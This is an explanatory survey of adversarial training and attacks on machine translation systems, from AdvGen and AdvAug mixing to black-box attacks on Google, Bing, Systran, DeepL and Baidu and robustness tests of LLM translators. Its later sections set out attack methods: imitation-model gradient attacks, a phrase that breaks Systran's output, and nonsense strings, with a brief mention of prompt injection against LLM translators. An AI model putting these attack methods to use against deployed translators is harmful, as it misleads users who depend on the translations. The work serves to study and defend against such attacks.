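For each training pair, AdvAug runs AdvGen twice. Both runs start from the same source sentence and reference, but AdvGen picks the source positions at random, so the two versions usually differ. AdvAug then draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and averages the two sources, x′ and x″, position by position:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i) = \lambda\,e(x_i') + (1-\lambda)\,e(x_i'')$$

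It averages the two altered decoder inputs in the same way, with the same λ.

The weight comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to α, which makes it symmetric around 0.5. A small α gives weights close to 0 or 1, so one version dominates, while a large α gives weights close to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues got their best results with α = 8, where more than 95% of the weights lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

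Suppose the source is "The committee approved the plan on Friday evening". The first version changes "approved" to "adopted", the second changes "Friday" to "Monday", and λ is 0.6. With invented two-dimensional embeddings, the two affected positions become:

| Position | First version | Second version | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | adopted (2, 1) | approved (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.4) |
| 7 | Friday (4, 0) | Monday (3, 1) | (3.6, 0.4) |

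Neither mixture is the embedding of any of the four words, and the method doesn't require a mixture to match any other word in the vocabulary. A reader can't judge whether (1.6, 1.4) is fluent because it is a vector, with no text to read.

As in the example, each average usually combines an original word with a substitute. With AdvGen's source ratio of 0.25, each version of a 20-subword sentence changes 5 positions. Two random sets of 5 share 1.25 positions on average, so 7.5 positions change in only one version. At the shared positions, both versions probably contain the same substitute, since AdvGen would choose it from the same candidates with the same gradient. With λ at 0.5, AdvAug therefore moves about 7.5 embeddings halfway to another word and 1.25 the whole way. The total movement equals the 5 full substitutions in a single AdvGen sentence, but it is spread over more words.

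AdvAug also changes what the model learns to predict. AdvGen trains on the words of the reference. AdvAug first runs the current model on the unaltered pair and records the probability q that it gives to each word v at each position j. These probabilities are the soft target for the mixture. If p stands for the model's probabilities on the mixture, the loss is

$$-\sum_j \sum_v q_j(v)\,\log p_j(v)$$

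The soft target for the German verb in the example might give a probability of 0.7 to "billigte", 0.2 to "genehmigte", which also means "approved", and the rest to other words. This lets the model learn that several translations are acceptable. A soft target doesn't correct a false pair, though. If AdvGen had changed "approved" to "rejected", the German verbs for approving would still get most of the probability, because the soft target comes from the original sentence.

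Finally, AdvAug leaves easy mixtures out of the loss. After t updates, it keeps roughly the hardest share r of them, where

$$r = 0.5^{\,t/\beta}$$

For Chinese-English, β was 250,000, so after 100,000 updates training would skip about the easiest 24% of the mixtures. This slightly favors invalid substitutes, because substitutes that contradict the target also make a mixture hard.

### Mixing unrelated sentence pairs

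AdvAug's second kind of mixture comes from image classification. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trained classifiers on weighted averages of two random images, with the labels averaged in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". This is meant to make the classifier's output change gradually between training examples, where it might otherwise vary unpredictably.

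AdvAug takes two unaltered sentence pairs from the same training batch, pads the shorter one, and takes a weighted average of their source embeddings, their decoder inputs and the model's predictions for them. If "The dog sleeps" has a weight of 0.6 and "She reads books" has 0.4, the target for the first German word is roughly 60% "Der" and 40% "Sie". The mixed source is not a real sentence, but its target changes with it. The target of an adversarial mixture, however, stays the same whatever the substitutes mean.

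Training on these mixtures alone is harder. With α at 32, which makes nearly every mixture an even blend, the model failed to converge. It trained well at the same setting when Cheng and colleagues added the ordinary loss on unmixed sentences.

### The gains in BLEU

The table gives the 2020 results. The averages over the five Chinese-English test sets are calculated from the separate scores.

| Training | Chinese-English, validation | Chinese-English, five test sets | English-German, test |
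|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.57 | 43.26 | 27.30 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.98 | 28.34 |
| Clean loss and unrelated mixtures | 46.73 | 44.91 | 28.58 |
| Clean loss and adversarial mixtures | 47.89 | 46.73 | not reported |
| Clean loss and both mixtures | **49.26** | **47.07** | **29.57** |

Training with both mixtures also beat AdvGen on two English-French test sets, scoring 43.03 against 41.76 on one and 40.91 against 39.46 on the other. It takes about 3.3 times as long as usual.

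The validation scores are a misleading guide to how much each mixture contributes. Adding the unrelated mixtures to the adversarial ones raises the validation score by 1.37 points but the test average by only 0.34, and it lowers the score on one of the five test sets by 0.77. Cheng and colleagues tuned α and the replacement ratios on the validation set, which may explain part of the difference. The adversarial mixtures, by contrast, lead AdvGen by more on the test sets (1.75 points) than on the validation set (0.94).

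However, some of that test lead may come from the setup. AdvGen's scores are identical to those in the 2019 paper, while the Transformer's test average is about half a point higher than in that paper. Compared with the Transformer in each method's own paper, AdvGen gained 2.23 points and the adversarial mixtures gained 3.47. The difference of 1.24 is probably a fairer estimate of the improvement.

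Mixing unrelated sentences (third row) uses no substitutes, candidate lists or gradients to choose words, yet it comes within 0.1 points of AdvGen on the Chinese-English test sets and slightly exceeds it on English-German. AdvGen did better on both English-French sets, by 0.27 and 0.72 points. Much of AdvGen's benefit on ordinary text may therefore be available without any adversarial sentences, natural or not.

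The claim about robustness has weaker support. When Cheng and colleagues repeated AdvGen's noise test, AdvAug scored higher than AdvGen at every noise level, but its lead shrank from 2.31 points on clean text to 1.87 when the test replaced 15% of the words. Over that range, AdvAug lost 7.50 points, AdvGen 7.06 and the Transformer 8.88. AdvAug translates noisy text better than AdvGen because it starts from a higher score, and this kind of noise lowers both scores by about the same amount.

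### What the averaging contributes

Cheng and colleagues also trained on two AdvGen sentences per pair without averaging them and saw no further gain over AdvGen. This suggests that AdvAug's gain didn't come from the extra altered sentence. But they give no score for this run and don't say whether it used soft targets or left out easy examples. If it used AdvGen's original settings, it differed from AdvAug in the averaging, the targets and the choice of examples.

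The paper's results for different values of α are a better test, because they vary the amount of averaging and presumably leave the rest of the method alone. These are the validation scores for the clean loss with adversarial mixtures:

| α | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 47.06 | 46.88 | 47.60 | **47.89** | 47.81 |

When α is 0.2, about two thirds of the mixtures give one version a weight above 0.9. The smaller weight averages 0.10, compared with 0.40 when α is 8. With α at 0.2, the model scores 47.06, barely above AdvGen's 46.95, even though it is trained with soft targets and selected hard examples. Raising α to 8, which mixes the two versions more evenly, adds 0.83 points. Each score appears to come from a single run, so averaging's exact share of the gain is uncertain, but the pattern suggests it is the main cause.

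Soft targets could still account for some of the gain. Cheng and colleagues say that soft targets are more effective than training on the reference, but they give no figures. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, added adversarial noise to the embeddings of an English-German Transformer. On two test sets, training towards the reference gained 0.46 and 0.59 BLEU over ordinary training, and training towards the model's own predictions on clean input gained 0.98 and 0.87. These are averages over five models, so chance affects them less than it affects most scores in this field. But the second method also computes the noise differently, so the soft targets may not explain the whole difference.

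*AdvAug* offers the intuition that averaging helps by making the adversarial examples more diverse. The variety of weights can't matter much, though, because the score is almost the same at an α of 8 as at 32, where about nine in ten weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A fixed weight of 0.5 might work as well. Diversity could still come from the larger number of positions that change in each mixture.

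Another explanation is that most changed embeddings in an even mixture move only halfway to the substitute, so they keep more of the original word. At half the distance, AdvGen's first-order estimate also has roughly a quarter of the error. A simple control would average the embeddings of one AdvGen sentence with those of the unaltered original. If that worked as well as AdvAug, the second altered sentence would be unnecessary.

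Smoothing is a third possible explanation. A model that has trained on points between words may respond less abruptly to small changes in its input. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) supports this idea for the original mixup method by proving that training on mixed pairs is equivalent to training on a modified version of each pair with zero-mean random noise added to both input and label. The training curves in *AdvAug* fit this explanation, but they would also fit greater diversity. The ordinary Transformer's BLEU peaked after about 20,000 updates and then fell as the model overfitted, while the models trained on mixtures showed no significant fall after 100,000.

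Experiments on images give a reason to doubt, without further evidence, that the explanation for mixup also applies to the adversarial mixtures. Zhang and colleagues tried mixing only images of the same class, which kept the label unchanged. On a task with ten kinds of object, the best error rate was 5.23%, compared with 5.18% for ordinary training and 4.24% for full mixup. Mixing inputs with the same label therefore did not reduce the error rate, yet AdvAug's adversarial mixtures, which also keep one target, were its more useful component. AdvAug mixes altered versions of a single sentence, so the altered words and the shorter steps may help more than the interpolation itself.

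### Must a mixture keep the meaning?

AdvAug keeps a single target for all mixtures of one sentence because, according to the paper, a mixture stays inside the same search limit as the sentences that it combines. For ordinary distance this is true. If a and b are both within ε of x, then

$$|\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b - x| \;\le\; \lambda|a-x| + (1-\lambda)|b-x| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

R, the limit in AdvGen's search formula, is meant to measure a difference in meaning, which need not behave like distance. The vectors that a model treats as "approved" could form two separate regions with "rejected" between them, and the model would then treat the average of two good synonyms as "rejected". This may be rare in practice, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and the midpoint of two embeddings tends to lie away from those of other words. For example, if three embeddings have length 1 and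 are at right angles, the midpoint of two of them is 0.71 from each and 1.22 from the third.

A more common problem is that the altered sentences may already be outside the limit, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing. AdvGen never computes R, so it may have replaced "approved" with "rejected" in one of the two versions of the committee sentence. Averaging that version with one that kept "approved" weakens the false word without removing it.

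The mixtures of unrelated sentences show that a training example can help without staying close in meaning to either sentence, provided that its target reflects both. Closeness in meaning matters more for the adversarial mixtures, because their target stays fixed. They still improved BLEU, which suggests that the model can tolerate some contradictory examples when it also trains on the clean pairs, but doesn't establish that the mixtures preserve meaning.

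### Noise added directly to embeddings

If the training input doesn't have to consist of words, one can skip word replacement altogether. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in a text and moved them a fixed total distance ε along it:

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{|g|}$$

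They acknowledged that the result corresponds to no word and that an attacker could hardly feed it to the model, so they proposed the method only for making a classifier more stable. They kept the embeddings at a standard scale so that the model couldn't make the noise negligible by lengthening them.

The direction of the noise mattered. On film reviews, the error rate was 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial noise. Miyato and colleagues explain that random noise is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss.

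In Cheng and colleagues' translation experiments, this kind of noise helped less than AdvGen. On the Chinese-English validation set, noise on the source embeddings scored 45.28, noise on both source and decoder embeddings 45.75, and AdvGen 46.95. They had suggested in the AdvGen paper that models quickly learn to absorb such noise. The model trained with noise on both sides was at least as stable as the AdvGen and AdvAug models. It lost 6.97 points from its clean-text score when 15% of words were replaced, slightly less than either of them, although its scores were lower throughout.

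Sato and colleagues also found that adding noise to both the source and decoder sides worked best. Noise on the source side alone generally helped more than noise on the decoder side alone, whereas in AdvGen's ablation the decoder input mattered most. This may be because a slightly shifted embedding is still recognisable, so it does less to train the decoder to handle a wrong previous word.

Embedding noise and word replacement may affect the embeddings in opposite ways. In Miyato and colleagues' film-review model, adversarial training moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth, because a small step away from "good" must not reverse the predicted opinion. The explanation in *AdvAug*, by contrast, is that its training pulls a word and its substitute together. The paper's example is a Chinese sentence that begins with "dan" (but). When "danshi", which also means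 "but", replaces it, the Transformer drops the word and garbles the rest of the sentence, while AdvAug's translation doesn't change. Pulling these synonyms together is useful, but doing the same to "approved" and "rejected" would teach the model to ignore a difference that the translation has to express.

AdvAug objects to embedding noise because limiting the noise vector's length doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. This is correct, but it also applies to AdvAug's own mixtures. Embedding noise at least has an explicit limit, ε, that can keep it well short of the nearest other word, while a mixture can reach a substitute with the opposite meaning.

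Gradients may not be needed, because word dropout is even simpler and did about as well as adversarial embedding noise. Takase and Kiyono set about a tenth of the word embeddings to zero, and their larger model scored 27.52 BLEU, against 27.34 with adversarial noise. Dropout also didn't slow training down. A zero vector carries no meaning, so it can't contradict the reference translation. They didn't test AdvAug, which has larger gains over the Transformer, so the result doesn't show that dropout could replace it.

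### Later methods

Three of the four people behind *AdvAug* went on to a method that mostly gives up averaging on the source side. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised and Supervised Joint Training for Resource-rich Machine Translation*, combine two sentences by taking each source position whole from one or the other:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)x_i', \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

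They still average the decoder inputs and the targets, using the model's attention to estimate how much each parent sentence contributes to each target word. One parent is an ordinary source sentence and the other is a target-language sentence with some words hidden, so an English source can contain German words and blanks.

Such a source is about as unnatural as text can be, yet the method gained 2.13 BLEU over the Transformer on English-German and 1.78 on English-French. This suggests that mixing can work without averaging source embeddings. The cause of the gains is unclear, however, because the method also learns from much extra target-language text and again uses the model's own predictions as soft targets. Cheng and colleagues phase in these predictions over the first 20,000 updates because they are unreliable early in training. The *AdvAug* paper doesn't describe a similar precaution.

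*Learning to Generalize to More* (2022) addresses whether meaning is preserved, which AdvAug only assumes. It trains an encoder that places source and target sentences in one shared space, and defines a region around each training pair that should contain only different ways of saying the same thing. The region's boundary marks the limit of equivalence, and the translation model trains on vectors sampled from inside it. The method learns this limit from data, whereas AdvGen doesn't compute one. The limit is only as good as the encoder, which would have to place a sentence containing "approved" far enough from the same sentence with "rejected" in its place.

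## Tests on online translators and large language models

The experiments so far mostly used research models from 2019 to 2023, many of them trained on a few million sentence pairs. Many people now translate with commercial services or with large language models, which learn from far more text. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) interprets the results of a yearly comparison at WMT, a machine translation conference. The comparison covered 16 languages and up to 36 models. Gemini 2.5 won most often in the human evaluation, and Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task. Findings from a 2019 Transformer may not apply to these systems.

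### Attacks on copies of public translators

A gradient attack requires the model's parameters, which companies keep secret, so Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained their own copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-German translators on the output of those systems. On a news test set, the copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. Wallace and colleagues attacked the copies using the first-order rule, then checked whether the altered sentences also worked on the real translators.

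In one test, researchers tried to turn a chosen word of the German translation into its opposite. In another, they replaced as much of an English sentence as they could without changing its translation, so that nonsense was translated into a fluent and hostile German sentence. Each test used 200 sentences.

| Translator | Opposites: worked on the copy (%) | Of those, worked on the translator (%) | Nonsense: worked on the copy (%) | Of those, worked on the translator (%) |
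|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5 | 22.0 | 88.0 | 17.5 |
| Bing | 79.5 | 12.0 | 90.5 | 14.5 |
| Systran | 77.0 | 23.0 | 91.0 | 11.0 |

Google's translator produced the chosen opposite for about 19% of the sentences, Systran's for 18% and Bing's for 10%, counting the attacks that had already failed on the copies. Using the copies helped, since attacks made on an ordinary Transformer trained on public data fooled Google only 8.8% of the time.

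Nobody rated how natural the altered sentences were. The nonsense is unnatural by design. In the other test, the attack changed 10% to 13% of the tokens and could choose replacements from the whole vocabulary. It could not insert the opposite word or its dictionary synonyms, which rules out the most obvious invalid examples. But it could still change the meaning in other ways, so some translations counted as wrong may be correct for the altered sentence.

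In one hand-picked example, when "it's over 100°F" was changed to "it's over 102°F" in a cry for help, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, or about 72°F. This is a clear failure because the new sentence is as natural as the old one and 22°C is wrong for both.

Wallace and colleagues also found a short phrase that ruined Systran's translations when added to the end of a sentence. The new translations scored 5.46 BLEU against Systran's translations without the phrase. Two random strings of the same length left scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the particular phrase caused the damage, not just the extra text. This is strong evidence of a defect in the translator, but no one would write such a sentence.

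All of these examples worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies. They also note that in 2019, without any attack, Google Translate drew criticism for translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" with "happy" in place of "sad".

### Russian strings that are not words

In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) used inputs even less like natural sentences. They looked for seven-letter strings that are not Russian words but that DeepL, Google or Yandex would translate into English words. They sent 1,000 requests to each translator, and the paper lists the 33 best results for each.

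Only 13 of DeepL's 33 outputs in these lists are English words or phrases, such as "Quickly" and "Dachshund". Most of the others spell out the Russian letters in the Latin alphabet, which is a sensible way to treat a non-word. About half of Yandex's outputs are words, and so are 30 of Google's, if names count. The paper gives no success rate for ordinary nonsense, and its longer examples were selected by hand.

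Some of the strings are close to real words. DeepL translated one as "former", and that string differs from the Russian word for "former" by one changed letter and one added letter. A translator that handles typing errors well should probably do this. DeepL also failed to translate some of its own English output back into Russian, in one case returning nothing, and this is harder to excuse.

These results have little bearing on word substitution, because the strings have no meaning to preserve and therefore no correct translation to compare with the output. The results do show that meaningless input can produce fluent output, which matters to a user who can't read the source language.

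### Failures without causes

Outside testing can show that an online translator made a particular error on a particular day, since anyone who reads both languages can compare the input with the output, as in the 22°C example. Outsiders can't determine the cause, because the company doesn't disclose its training data, its model or any processing it applies to the text.

*Translate your gibberish* lists 33 strings for Google's translator, which translated eleven of them as "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All eleven begin with the hard sign, a letter that never starts a Russian word. The newspaper uses that letter as its emblem, so it is reasonable to guess that Google's model learned the association from web pages, but only Google could confirm this.

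Companies also replace their models without notice. Chertkov and colleagues got most of their Google results through an older browser that loaded an older version of the translator, and they warn that current browsers don't fully reproduce those results. When an example stops working, the company may have trained a better model, or it may only have blocked that phrase or added a spelling corrector. The rates from 2020 therefore describe the translators of that time, and nobody outside the companies can say which weaknesses remain.

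Outsiders usually can't compute the translation loss either, so they often look for inconsistent outputs instead. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a general form of this approach, called metamorphic testing, which needs no reference answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, such as replacing a word with a synonym that should leave a classifier's label unchanged. Translation is harder to test this way because a synonym in the source can properly lead to a different word in the translation, so someone still has to judge whether the translation's meaning has changed and whether it should have.

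### Newer models and typing errors

The best comparison of older and newer translators concerns spelling. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) tested four kinds of system. OPUS models are small Transformers, each trained on one language pair, and belong to the same Marian family that TransFool attacked. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, and the version tested has 3.3 billion parameters. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI.

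They added typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set and fitted a straight line to the drop in COMET, the neural score for translation quality. The slope estimates how many points a model would lose if every word had an error. These are the results for English-French, where the four systems are almost equal on clean text:

| Model | Clean score | Loss: letters swapped | Loss: letter missing | Loss: letter doubled | Loss: neighbouring key |
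|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 71.02 | 64.33 | 47.42 | 73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 21.81 | 21.56 | 3.60 | 25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 18.70 | 18.64 | 2.88 | 27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | **88.83** | **4.46** | **7.32** | **1.32** | **8.17** |

The references stay valid in this test. Peters and Martins note that none of the open models used a technique designed to make them robust. Size and the number of languages don't explain the difference by themselves. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size did much better.

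GPT-3.5's figures warrant more caution because its training data is secret and could include the test sentences with their translations. This would help it recognise a sentence despite the typing errors. Peters and Martins include GPT-3.5 because it translates well, but say that its unknown design makes it difficult to draw scientific conclusions.

Peters and Martins's test on social media posts is less exposed to this problem because the posts have no published reference translations. People had already edited the posts by hand, replacing non-standard words, about 7% of the English words, with standard ones. Peters and Martins translated both versions of each post and estimated the quality of each translation with a network that needs no reference. For English-German, OPUS scored 6.54 points lower on the original posts than on the edited ones, NLLB 2.73 lower, Tower 1.74 lower and GPT-3.5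 1.15 lower. These edits are closer to word substitution than typing errors are, and a person had checked that the two versions meant the same, but slang and misspellings still differ from ordinary words in unexpected places.

### Why robustness to typing errors doesn't carry over

A translator should correct a typing error, treating "aproved" as "approved", but it should translate a substituted word such as "rejected" as written. A model that relies heavily on the words that usually appear in such a sentence will do well on the misspelling but may get the substitution wrong.

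*Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) examines the conflict between robustness and faithfulness by changing the order of the source words. It calls a model robust if it still produces the translation of the original sentence, and faithful if its translation reflects the change. The models tended to be robust, which the paper suggests can be seen as hallucinating a translation of the unaltered sentence. This behaviour would count as a success in many of the noise tests on research models.

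Ordinary changes of wording can also matter a great deal. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) made very small edits that left sentences grammatical and meaningful, and found that the translation models of the time behaved erratically. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) had a language model paraphrase English verbal idioms before translation. The English-German score on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET, rose by 5.89 points for Madlad, a multilingual translation model, and by 31.96 for OPUS. The English-Czech score rose by 18.62 and 33.96 points respectively.

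Paraphrases intended to preserve meaning had large effects here. However, they made the sentences easier to translate, whereas an attack searches for wording that makes them harder. All four systems in the experiment are dedicated translation models, so the result doesn't show how language models handle the same idioms.

### Synonym substitution on Google, Ali and Baidu

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, developed an attack for text classifiers and also tried it on three public translators. It replaces words with synonyms from an automatic tool. A small classifier chooses which words to replace, so the translation loss plays no part. The comparison includes TransFool, which can attack a public translator by using another translation model's gradients, and an attack based on *Translate your gibberish*. The table shows how much of its BLEU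 score each translator lost, in per cent:

| Attack | French: Google | French: Ali | French: Baidu | Chinese: Google | Chinese: Ali | Chinese: Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, one attempt | 23 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 57 | 57 |
| New attack, five attempts | **27** | **49** | **46** | **47** | **64** | 60 |
| TransFool | 21 | 24 | 23 | 41 | 57 | 54 |
| Attack from *Translate your gibberish* | 20 | 38 | 36 | 38 | **64** | **68** |

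The attack's largest lead over the best earlier attack is 0.11. The improvement of up to 0.64 over earlier results stated in the abstract is actually the loss itself. For Chinese on Baidu, an earlier attack did more damage.

It is also unclear how much of the loss consists of translation errors. A sentence encoder gave the new attack's sentences an average similarity to the originals of 0.86 to 0.88, and there were no human ratings. The attack stops when similarity falls below 0.94, but it keeps the sentence that crossed this threshold, so the final similarity has no guaranteed minimum. The comparison also lacks a baseline of randomly chosen synonyms, which would have shown how far BLEU falls without a search for damaging words.

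The TransFool figures are the closest evidence here on loss-guided substitution against public translators. They may be older than the paper, which cites Baidu's translator as accessed in October 2023.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only on classification, although the caption of their translation results also names these models. One altered version of each text changed GPT-4.1's label for about half of the texts, both for emotions in tweets and for opinions in film reviews. When GPT-4o paraphrased the altered tweets first, the share of tweets with changed labels fell from 50.3% to 36.0%. Some of the label changes may be correct, because the film-review task distinguishes "negative" from "very negative", and replacing "awful" with "bad" could reasonably make a very negative review merely negative.

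### Tests of current systems

Recent benchmarks cover current translators but do not test word substitutions. *ComplexityMT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Google's translation service, Tower and two sizes of TranslateGemma between February and May 2026. It relates translation quality to the difficulty of the source text, rated on the scale used for language learners. GPT-5.4 produces one of the two quality scores, so it also judges its own translations.

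*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) has more than 10,000 samples and finds that current systems still struggle with such text, often losing the tone and style of the original, especially in emotional posts. This weakness occurs on natural input, but the cause may be slang and cultural references more than sensitivity to single words.

WMT also accepts specialised test sets from researchers. One, Bawden and Sagot's *RoCS-MT*, contains Reddit comments with spelling errors, missing vowels and acronyms. Each comment comes with a manually standardised version and professional translations into five languages. Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that they knew of no corpus with original text, standardised versions and translations, although *RoCS-MT* had been part of WMT in 2023. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) corrects some of the references and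 adds alternatives for cases where the speaker's gender is unknown.

The same design would suit word substitution, with a synonym replacing the spelling error and a bilingual reader confirming that the reference translation still fits. Researchers have hardly tried loss-guided substitution on language models used as translators. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) still attacks conventional translation models. Language models also have their own failures, such as obeying an instruction in the text instead of translating it, which *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) examines.

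The missing experiment is technically feasible because Tower's parameters are public. Researchers can compute the probability that Tower gives to a reference translation and the gradient for each source word. They could then compare loss-guided synonyms with random ones on Tower and on an older model such as OPUS, using only pairs that a bilingual reader has approved.
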